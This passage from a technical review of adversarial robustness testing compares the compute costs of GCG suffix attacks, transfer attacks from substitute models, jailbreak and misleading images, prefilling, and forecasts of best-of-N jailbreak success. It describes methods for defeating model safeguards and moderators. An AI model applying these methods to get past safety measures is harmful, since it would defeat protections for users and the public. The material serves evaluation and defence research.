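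| Method | Attack | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 19.2 | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Correction only, attack on the full model | 19.2 | 3.9 | 23.1 |
| Correction, attack on the pruned copy | 16.0 | 3.9 | 19.9 |

By this count, pruning reduces the total from 23.1 to 19.9, a saving of 14%. The paper's total after pruning is 19.6, a saving of 15%. To save 20%, pruning would have to shrink the whole copy by nearly a quarter, not just its MLP blocks.

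Together, the two changes cut compute by 29.6% on average across three models. The next table shows the compute per example and the share of film reviews on which GCG succeeded after training.

| Model | LAT, TFLOPs | Both changes, TFLOPs | LAT, GCG success | Both changes, GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 14% | 33% |

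Two of these reductions need correcting, Llama's upward and Qwen's downward. The figure of 139.8 for Llama fits the appendix only if the attack ran on the full model. With a pruned copy it would be about 121, a reduction of 28% instead of 16%. For Qwen, the new method attacks layer 18 while the LAT baseline attacks layer 8, so each backward pass in LAT goes through more layers. If both attacked layer 18, the reduction would be about 34% instead of 41%. Qwen's measured running time fell by only 12.7%, though its peak memory fell by 74%.

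Most of the lost robustness on Pythia comes from the correction. GCG succeeded on 26% of reviews with the correction and a full-size attack, and on 33% with the pruned copy, but with 100 reviews this difference could be due to chance. On the spam task, the pruned copy gave better protection than the full model, with GCG succeeding on 8% of messages instead of 26%. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that pruning removed neurons irrelevant to the task. Heavier pruning weakened protection on both tasks, and with half the neurons removed, GCG succeeded on 89% of reviews and 76% of spam messages. All these tests used only ten GCG steps, so a longer attack would probably succeed more often.

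### The value of a check against the target

The copy with half its MLP neurons still has two-thirds of the model's parameters, yet training with it was almost useless. GPT-2 has less than 2% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, and using it as a draft model did not harm the attack. A draft model only sorts candidates, while the pruned copy has to supply the direction of every attack step. The pruned copy's mistakes also matter more, because the training step uses its δ even when that δ is useless. In probe sampling, the target model's own loss determines which string is selected, so a bad draft only makes the attack miss some good candidates. The worst of the seven drafts lowered success from 66% to 57%.

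Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such a check in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, using a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model to guide an attack on the 7-billion version. The attack had to make the target produce an exact harmful string. It never succeeded when the larger model did the whole search, but succeeded 38.8% of the time when the target scored a shortlist at each step.

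Checking the draft model against the target takes compute, which limits the saving. Probe sampling always runs the target on a random 32 of the 512 candidates, so even with a perfect draft model that took no compute, scoring would still need at least a sixteenth of the original compute. The check also cannot recover a good candidate that the draft model discarded and the random 32 missed.

Checking the pruned copy would take little compute. Each training step already computes the full model's loss under the δ from the copy, so the developer would only need to run the eight-step attack on the full model for one batch in 20 and compare the two losses to see how much the copy was missing. On Pythia this would add about 1 TFLOP per example on average, or 5% of the total, and it would have exposed the randomly pruned copy's weakness long before the end of training.

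## Attacks made on a substitute model

A search that uses a draft model still depends on the target model. A tester can also run the whole search on a substitute model and use the target only to check the finished inputs, which takes one forward pass per picture or one reply per prompt. An input transfers if it makes the target fail too. This can save a lot of compute, since a GCG step on a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes about 1/16 as much compute as one on a model with 8 billion.

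### Why attacks transfer

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten theories of transfer. One is that different models learn the same fragile features. A training set contains many patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can erase. Suppose the cat photographs have a texture, too faint for people to notice, that the dog photographs lack. A network can use this texture to tell them apart. Another network trained on similar photographs will probably use it too, so an attack that alters the texture fools both.

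Gradients offer another explanation. An attack on the substitute moves the input in a direction that raises the substitute's loss, and if the target's gradient points in a similar direction, the target's loss rises too. The two directions needn't be close. Suppose the target is the single unit from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, with 150,528 input values and weights of equal size m, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 55% of the inputs and the opposite sign for the other 45%. Moving each input by ε in whichever direction raises the substitute's sum then shifts the target's sum by 10% of the largest possible shift, or about 15,000 × ε × m. A random change of the same size typically shifts it by only about 390 × ε × m.

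Attacks made on simpler or shallower substitutes tend to transfer better to complex models. This is probably because a complex substitute's loss has many small rises and dips that the target doesn't share, so a search that follows them gains nothing on the target.

These explanations are compatible, since two models that use the same features tend to have similar gradients. But much of the evidence comes from tests on models that are easy to attack. According to Djilani and colleagues, the experiments behind five of the ten theories used only undefended targets.

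### Choosing a substitute

Testers often attack several substitutes at once. They add up the models' losses and search for one change that raises the total, which makes the attack less likely to rely on a quirk of a single model. The compute per step rises with the combined size of the substitutes.

A tester can also get variety from one model. Ghost Networks alters the connections that skip layers, which needs no training. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) continues the substitute's training at a high learning rate and uses the resulting versions. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, each extra round of training takes about 3.8 million passes, counting three per picture. That is as much compute as 380 attack steps on 5,000 pictures, but the tester needs to do this training only once.

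Most testers download substitutes that someone else trained, so their compute bills don't include the training. The bills also leave out the work of writing jailbreak templates. Models closely related to the target, such as versions saved earlier in its training, are harder for an outsider to get.

### Matching the target's robustness

Djilani and colleagues attacked networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. LGV, a transfer attack, used an ordinary substitute and succeeded on 90.1% of pictures against an ordinary ResNet50, a standard image classifier, but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, which had full access to the adversarially trained network, succeeded on 43.8%, about 15 times as many as LGV.

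In another test, which evidently allowed larger changes, taking five times as many steps raised LGV's success rate on the robust network only from 15.2% to 16.4%.

A better-matched substitute helped more. The table shows the success rates of two attacks with ordinary and robust substitutes. Ghost Networks never queries the target. BASES attacks an ensemble of substitutes and uses the target's responses to adjust each one's weight.

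| Attack | Ordinary ResNet50, ordinary substitute | Ordinary ResNet50, robust substitute | Robust Swin-L, ordinary substitute | Robust Swin-L, robust substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

On average across all the attacks, robust substitutes raised the success rate on robust targets by 6.4 percentage points and lowered it on the ordinary target by 35.2. This fits the theory of fragile features. A search on an ordinary substitute finds features that a robust target hardly uses, while a robust substitute has fewer fragile features to find.

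An outsider who doesn't know whether the target is robust is safest attacking both a robust and a non-robust substitute, and counting a failure if either attack works on the target. This roughly doubles the compute, and the measured failure rate will probably still be too low. AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of pictures against Swin-L, three times as many as Ghost Networks with the robust substitute.

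Transfer attacks can also rank models wrongly. The next table compares three adversarially trained networks.

| Target | AutoAttack | LGV | Ghost Networks | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| ResNet50 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 42.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 15.1% |

ResNet18 is the most vulnerable model under AutoAttack but looks the safest under both transfer attacks and the study's eight other transfer-only attacks. The differences between models under these ten attacks are a point or less, and the attacks are too similar to count as independent tests, but none of them shows the true order of vulnerability. Square Attack, which queries the target and needs no substitute, ranks the models in the same order as AutoAttack.

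Across a wider range of networks, those that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted black-box attacks better too. One exception was a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on RobustBench, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitutes. A transfer attack's success rate depends on both how vulnerable the target is and how much it resembles the substitute, so a single rate can't show how much each contributed.

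### Universal suffixes for language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and used it to search for a single suffix that works on many requests and several models. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. At every step, it picks the token swap with the lowest total loss. With 25 requests and 512 candidates, that takes 12,800 forward passes per step on each substitute.

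Zou and colleagues made adversarial suffixes using small open models, mainly versions of Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues note that Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT, which may explain the high rates on OpenAI's models.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such suffixes on 13 open models. It used three sets of substitutes from the original study and made three suffixes with each, allowing up to 24 hours per search. It measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful answers, so requests that a model would answer without the suffix did not count as transfer.

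Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average rise in attack success was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B. All three had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). Models that had only learned to imitate good answers were easier to attack, even though some of them refused most plain harmful requests.

Using preference-trained models as substitutes did not help. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. However, the search often failed even on the substitute it used. Suffixes made directly on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Hardly any attacks succeeded in the first place, so we can learn little from their failure to transfer about whether the two models share weaknesses.

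The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also tested several preference-trained open models, and used a more varied set of requests because 25 of the original ones contain the word "bomb". They judged the answers with a safety classifier, while the original study looked for stock refusal phrases. The 2023 results show that suffixes can transfer to a closed model, but a tester can't rely on this, given the later results.

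### Ten thousand suffixes per model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties associated with transfer. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 trials per model. Most of their analysis therefore concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. The judge seems reliable, since a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

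Their measurements use a model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled here to length 1. Let a be the activation for a plain request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. The three properties are:

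refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at right angles to r

Suppose r points along the first of two axes, and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 5, the suffix push is 4, and the orthogonal shift is 3.

Ball and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each property affects the odds of success when the other two are at their averages. The numbers below are the changes in log odds when a property rises by one standard deviation.

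| Property | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor of transfer. An increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 21 on Qwen. High refusal connectivity makes transfer less likely on three of the models. In tests of each property alone, a larger orthogonal shift always went with more success, but in the combined regression its effect is small and changes sign from model to model.

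Similarity in meaning between the two requests mattered much less, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in success and almost none on Vicuna. A suffix made for one hacking request may therefore work no better on another hacking request than a suffix made for an unrelated one. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others, so each suffix is worth trying on the whole set of requests.

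Some link with suffix push is to be expected, because a suffix that makes a model comply should move its activations away from refusal, whatever the cause. To test for a causal role, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The share of successful trials rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the two worst. In a smaller test, favouring orthogonal shift raised the share from about 1.5% to 2.7%. These gains support a causal role, but most attempts still failed.

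The measurement also needs the target's activations, so an outsider can't use it to predict whether a suffix will work on a closed model. A developer could use it to discard weak suffixes after one forward pass, before using compute to generate and judge a reply.

Only Llama 3.2 and Qwen were tested for transfer between models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. This difference could come entirely from the targets, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. Testing whether a better-defended substitute yields stronger suffixes would require comparing suffixes from both models on the same third model. The regression for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 showed no significant effects, probably because there were so few successes.

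### A small model in place of a large one

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether transfer saves compute. They ran up to ten steps of GCG on a substitute model and tried the resulting suffixes on Qwen3-8B, which they treated as a closed model. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Their risk-compute curves rise over the first few steps and then flatten, so the attack never reached 50% risk.

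The substitute is the preference-trained version of Tulu 3, with 8 billion parameters, in the paper's description of the set-up, but Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results, tables and figures. Qwen2.5 0.5B is more likely to be the model used. The reported efficiency of 0.0049 risk per TFLOP and final risk of 15% imply at most about 31 TFLOPs per request. A single GCG step on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 210 TFLOPs, so the efficiency figure can't include a search on Tulu 3.

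Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target. It may also come from their rule of ending an attack at the first success. The substitute, Qwen2.5 0.5B, complies with many requests after a step or two. If the search ended when the substitute complied, most suffixes would have stopped improving then, and the curve would flatten whatever the target was. Running every search for 250 steps, regardless of success, would show whether more compute helps.

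They report no direct attack on Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how much of its vulnerability the transfer attack exposed. The nearest comparison is the smaller Qwen3-4B, where ten steps of direct GCG succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests and ready-made templates on 86%. They also give no success rate for Qwen3-8B without a suffix. Some of the 15% may be requests the model would have answered anyway, or responses the judge wrongly counted as successes.

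Filling both gaps would take little compute. Ten steps of direct GCG on 20 requests would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOPs, half as much as the 250-step attack on a single request to Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, and plain requests would take far less.

### Jailbreak images and misleading images

Studies of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, seem to conflict. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They looked for an image that makes a model answer many kinds of harmful text requests, and set no limit on how the image could look.

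One study attacked 30 models one at a time. The search always found an image that worked on the attacked model in fewer than 500 gradient steps, but these images had little or no effect on any other model. They transferred no better between models that shared a language model or a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors. Attacking eight models together produced images that worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

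The search on eight models took about as many steps as the search on one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images can vary in so many ways that a search can succeed against eight models without finding a weakness that other models share. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, which allows roughly 10^1,900,000 different images, compared with about 10^100 suffixes of 20 tokens.

Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. Images made on a partly trained version of the target became less effective as training continued. An image made after one round of training still worked partly after 1.25 or 1.5 rounds,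 but after three rounds the score was only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

For most of the close relatives, attacks made on an ensemble of eight others brought the score on the one left out near its maximum. This is of limited use for saving compute, because an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of the target, and a developer who has them can usually attack the target itself.

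Two years later, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. They had a different goal, which was to alter a picture so that a model would describe it as a chosen other scene, such as a market. A judge compared the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen scene, and counted a success if their similarity was above 0.5. No pixel could change by more than 16/255.

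Their substitutes were three versions of CLIP, an open model that represents pictures and captions in a common vector space. The search moves the altered picture towards the chosen picture and its caption, and away from its own caption. In simplified form, it minimises:

loss = −(average similarity) + λ × (variance of similarity)

It takes the average and the variance over the three substitutes and ten random crops of the picture. The variance term penalises a change that works well on one substitute or crop and badly on another. The search also switches off random parts of the substitutes and uses several of their later layers, so the change has to work on more versions of each model.

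Using more substitutes and crops raised the success rate but took longer. On six of the commercial models, the success rate was 60.0% with one CLIP model, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. With three CLIP models, reducing the crops from ten to three lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 71.7% and the time per picture from about 245 to 86 seconds on one consumer graphics card. For 1,000 pictures, that is about 68 hours with ten crops and 24 hours with three.

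This attack does not refute the earlier failure to find transferable jailbreaks. Nie and colleagues gave each picture the visual features of another real scene, and any model that describes pictures well has to represent such features. A jailbreak image, by contrast, has to change how the language model responds to a separate request. Its effect may depend on the connector, which passes visual information to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence of this, since jailbreak images did not transfer between two models that differed only in whether the connector had a separate stage of training.

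Misleading images can still cause a safety failure. When Nie and colleagues asked models to moderate unsafe pictures, the attack lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. But hiding an unsafe picture from a moderator and making a model write harmful instructions are different attacks, so a tester can't use one to measure the other.

The results also show how much the success of a transfer attack depends on the method. An earlier method, M-Attack, used the same three CLIP models and succeeded on only 36.2% of pictures across the ten commercial models. The rank correlation between the two methods' results is about 0.65. Grok 4.3 ranks in the middle under M-Attack but is the most vulnerable under the newer attack. A tester with only the older method would have underestimated every model's vulnerability and ranked several models in the wrong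 order.

### Faults that the substitute lacks

Even a poor substitute can supply inputs that prove a weakness in the target. Checking them takes little compute, so even a low transfer rate can be useful. At a rate of 2.9%, 5,000 pictures give a developer about 145 failing inputs to examine.

But those inputs show only weaknesses that the target shares with the substitute. Schaeffer and colleagues found a jailbreak image for each of the 30 models they attacked individually. A tester who tried the images from 29 of those models on the thirtieth would have found almost nothing and might have called it safe, even though a direct attack broke it in fewer than 500 steps. Testing with a substitute is most likely to miss faults that come from the target's own training, which may be the ones its developer most needs to find.

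Transfer can still help locate a cause when a developer has models that differ in one known way. An adversarial input that also works on other developers' models suggests a common source, such as similar training data. If the input stops working after a single change in training, that change affected something the attack relies on. The comparison of connector training used this method and pointed to a part of the model that the adversarial images alone would not have revealed.

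## Predicting expensive results from cheap tests

A developer may save dozens of versions of a model during training and want to know which one is hardest to jailbreak. Running a strong attack on every version would take months of GPU time, and the developer doesn't need failing inputs from versions that nobody will release. In this case, it may be enough to have a proxy score, which is the result of a short test used to predict the result of a long one.

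### One long test and three short ones

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared such scores on 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their long test combines six attacks, which produce 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests from AdvBench. GCG supplies 250 of these prompts, one from each step. AmpleGCG, a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's, supplies 200, and another 112 are handwritten templates. The other 165 come from PAIR, BEAST and AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from old templates. The target model gives one reply to each prompt. The combined attack on a request succeeds if two judges agree that at least one of the 727 replies is harmful.

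The first short test, direct prompting, just sends the plain request. The second, prefilling, also writes the start of the model's answer, with words such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. The third is an embedding-space attack. These are the average times on an H100 GPU:

| Test | Time per request | Time for 300 requests | Full suite takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request or prefilled answer | 1 second | 5 minutes | 1,731 times as long |
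| Embedding attack | 5 seconds | 25 minutes | 346 times as long |
| Full suite | 1,731 seconds | 144 hours | |

The gap is probably wider in FLOPs. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, 250 GCG steps alone take as much compute as nearly 22,000 replies, while direct prompting needs only one reply.

### How well the scores agree

Besides Spearman's correlation and the linear correlation, Beyer and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

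Across six model families, direct prompting had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full suite and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. If there were no ties, this means direct prompting ordered about 91% of pairs the same way as the full suite. The other two tests had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The 0.90 is probably for the embedding attack, since Beyer and colleagues conclude that prefilling is generally the worst of the three predictors.

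Direct prompting did poorly on linear correlation, because it succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests for all but the most vulnerable models. The headline linear correlation of 0.87 therefore presumably comes from the embedding attack. (The workshop version of the paper gives 0.86 for the linear correlation and 0.97 for Spearman's.)

The pattern was similar among versions of Llama 3 8B. Direct prompting ranked the models at least as well as the other two tests, but its linear correlation was only 0.62.

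To compare training checkpoints, they trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and saved versions after 1 to 300 steps. All three scores rose and fell with the full suite's. In the text they report that direct prompting ranked the checkpoints clearly better, but in a figure caption they describe the three as similarly predictive. They also compared four checkpoints from an adversarial training run. Agreement was again high, but a random ordering of four checkpoints would match the full suite's exactly one time in 24.

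A cheap test can also agree fairly easily with an expensive one across checkpoints from a single training run. If the model becomes steadily safer during training, the number of training steps would rank the checkpoints just as well as any test. A run in which robustness peaks and then declines would be a better trial, because the developer would need the cheap test's score to find the peak.

### Ranking models with a test that rarely succeeds

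A test that fails on more than 95% of requests can still rank models correctly. Suppose a model's resistance to different requests follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a plain request succeeds only where resistance is below zero. A strong attack lowers resistance to every request by 3, so it succeeds wherever resistance was below 3.

| Model's average resistance | Plain request succeeds | Strong attack succeeds |
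|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 31% |

Both success rates depend on the same average, so they put the models in the same order, but the relationship between them isn't linear. Between the first two models, the plain rate falls by 1.7 percentage points and the strong rate by 15. Between the last two, they fall by 0.6 and 38 points. This would explain why direct prompting had a high rank correlation but a poor linear one.

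The order no longer holds if the attack works better on some models than on others. If a defence in the second model limited the drop in resistance to 1, the strong attack would succeed on only 7% of requests. That model would be the safest of the three, although its plain score had not changed. Developers can also improve a model's plain score by training it to refuse plain requests, without making it harder to attack. The correlation of 0.94 is evidence that such cases were uncommon among the models Beyer and colleagues chose, but it can't rule them out for a new model.

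### How many requests it takes

A test with few requests can miss a model's failures entirely. If a model fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is 0.99^n, which is 61% for 50 requests and 5% for 300. With 50 requests, several models of different quality may all show no failures.

Even 300 requests don't reliably distinguish two fairly safe models. If one fails on 1% of requests and the other on 2%, the expected counts are three failures and six, but the safer model still has about a 20% chance of failing at least as often as the other.

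This matches what Beyer and colleagues found when they varied the number of requests. The embedding attack ranked the models better than direct prompting with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. Its advantage on small sets arises because it succeeds more often and so produces fewer zeros. Running the embedding attack on 50 requests takes about as long as sending 250 requests directly, so the choice depends more on how many good requests the tester has than on time.

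Testing safer models will take more requests. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 plain requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running them would take 50 minutes, less than the full suite takes for two requests, but few collections contain 3,000 distinct harmful requests.

### Six attacks as the standard of truth

The correlations measure agreement with six particular attacks, and these overlap. AmpleGCG imitates GCG, and AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates. None of the six spans several turns of conversation or was adapted to a particular model. A model that resists all six but would fall to a seventh will look safe on both the short test and the long one.

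The long test also gives the judges 727 chances to be wrong about each request. If the two judges agreed by mistake on one harmless reply in 1,000, and these mistakes were independent, 52% of requests would count as successes even if every reply were harmless. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Noise in the suite would usually lower its correlation with a proxy, but false alarms that affect the same models in both tests would raise the correlation.

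The models are also less varied than their number suggests, since 16 of the 36 listed in the appendix are versions of Llama 3 8B. The list includes 24 published models and 12 checkpoints from the training runs, which is three more than the stated total. None of the 36 is anywhere near the size of the strongest current models, so the correlations may not hold for those.

A developer can still save a lot of time by using these scores only to draw up a shortlist. Direct prompting on 33 models takes less than three hours. Running the full suite on the best three then takes about 430 GPU hours, compared with 4,760 for all 33. Including one or two low-scoring models in the full run would show whether direct prompting still ranks models in roughly the right order.

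### From a hundred tries to a thousand

A tester can also keep the model and the attack the same, and predict what a larger number of tries would achieve. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) does this for an attack that alters a request at random, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals, and keeps trying until an altered version works. The success rate S after N tries roughly follows the curve:

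−log S ≈ a × N^(−b)

With a = 2 and b = 0.3, the success rate would be 14% after one try, 78% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000. Curves fitted to 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 7,200 with an error of 6.3% for image inputs and 2.5% for audio. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where such curves come from and predict them from only 100 tries. If a single try works on a particular request with probability θ, then N tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. A simple forecast uses each request's observed success rate as its θ, but this sets θ to zero for requests with no successes so far. If θ is actually 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all of the first 100 tries fail.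 The forecast would then predict that no try will ever succeed, although there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 tries would.

Their method, SABER, assumes that the values of θ for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The success rate after N tries is then approximately:

S(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

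Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The most accurate version of SABER replaces the constant in brackets with the success rate measured after a small number of tries, n:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 75% of requests in 100 tries and α is 0.37. With 1,000 tries, the share of requests still unbroken should fall by a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3, from 25% to about 11%. The predicted success rate is therefore about 89%.

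Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges, on 159 HarmBench requests. They ran 10,000 tries per request to measure the true success rates, then gave SABER 100 tries per request to predict them. On average, its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points, while the simple forecast was off by 12. The largest error was six points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. SABER underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

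The method needs a tenth as many tries, a far smaller saving than a proxy score gives. In a simulation with 10,000 total tries, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests, so a tester who can find more requests should add those rather than try each one more times.

The exponent α also shows which attack will gain most from more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's judge, α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and 0.37 for random text changes. Ten times as many tries leave 69% of the resistant requests unbroken with ADV-LLM and 43% with random changes. ADV-LLM does better after one try, but random changes overtake it by the fifteenth.

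All these formulas assume that each try is independent of the others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that their own first experiment broke this assumption. One of their attacks always sent the same prompt, and the target model ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its replies, so their 100 recorded tries were in effect one try repeated. They recommend counting the distinct replies.

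Their corrected experiments show why the average success rate per try poorly predicts how many requests will succeed at least once over many tries. On Gemma 2 9B, with 100 tries at each of 100 requests, one defence stopped 99.8% of tries and let through about 20 replies, while another stopped 95.6% and let through about 440. Yet 12 requests got past the first defence at least once and only ten got past the second, because the second defence's failures were concentrated on a few requests.

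### The requests that resist longest

A forecast for large N depends on the hardest requests, and 100 tries give little information about those. If θ is 0.01% for a request, there is a 99% chance that the first 100 tries all fail, as they would on a request that nothing can break. But 10,000 tries would have a 63% chance of breaking the first request and no chance of breaking the second. The forecast therefore relies on the assumed shape of the Beta curve near zero.

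The basic form of SABER assumes that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. The Beta curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for nine of their 12 combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. They attribute the poor fits to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeed, a pattern that is hard to fit with a single curve.

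Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, the average chance of success per try is e^(−E), where E is a barrier that differs from request to request and follows a bell curve. The share of requests that resist N tries is then the average of:

exp(−N × e^(−E))

A bell curve of barriers contains fewer extremely hard requests than SABER's Beta curve. Each tenfold increase in the number of tries, N, therefore removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before, and the exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent was 0.1 at two tries and passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries.

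To test the extrapolation, Biroli fitted the model to 100 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests and predicted the share of requests that a chat model would still resist after up to 10,000 versions. Most alterations added random noise to the embeddings rather than changing the text. On two Qwen2.5 chat models, the predicted share was typically off by a factor of 1.2. With SABER's Beta curve, it was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

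This is a limited advance for a tester who wants to save compute. The fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as the 10,000-try attack it was meant to predict. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. Their accuracy differed only when less than 0.1% of requests still resisted, which is less than one of the 400 requests. The rising exponent matters more when many requests keep resisting. With stricter judging, the attack never succeeded on up to 43 of the 400, and Biroli's forecasts were still more accurate.

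The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of curve. On the same replies, the main judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample from one of the models without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of HarmBench's, so a forecast fitted to the main judge's labels mostly predicts false alarms.

### The worst query among a hundred thousand

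A released model faces a great many different queries rather than repeated tries at a fixed list, and one of them may be far more dangerous than anything in the test set. For this problem, the relevant tail is at the other end of the distribution, among the queries most likely to succeed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful output. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three patterns that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. This gives:

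−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

They find c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. If one query in 100 has a p above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 3%, then by this formula one in 10,000 should exceed about 7%, and one in 100,000 about 13%.

They tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

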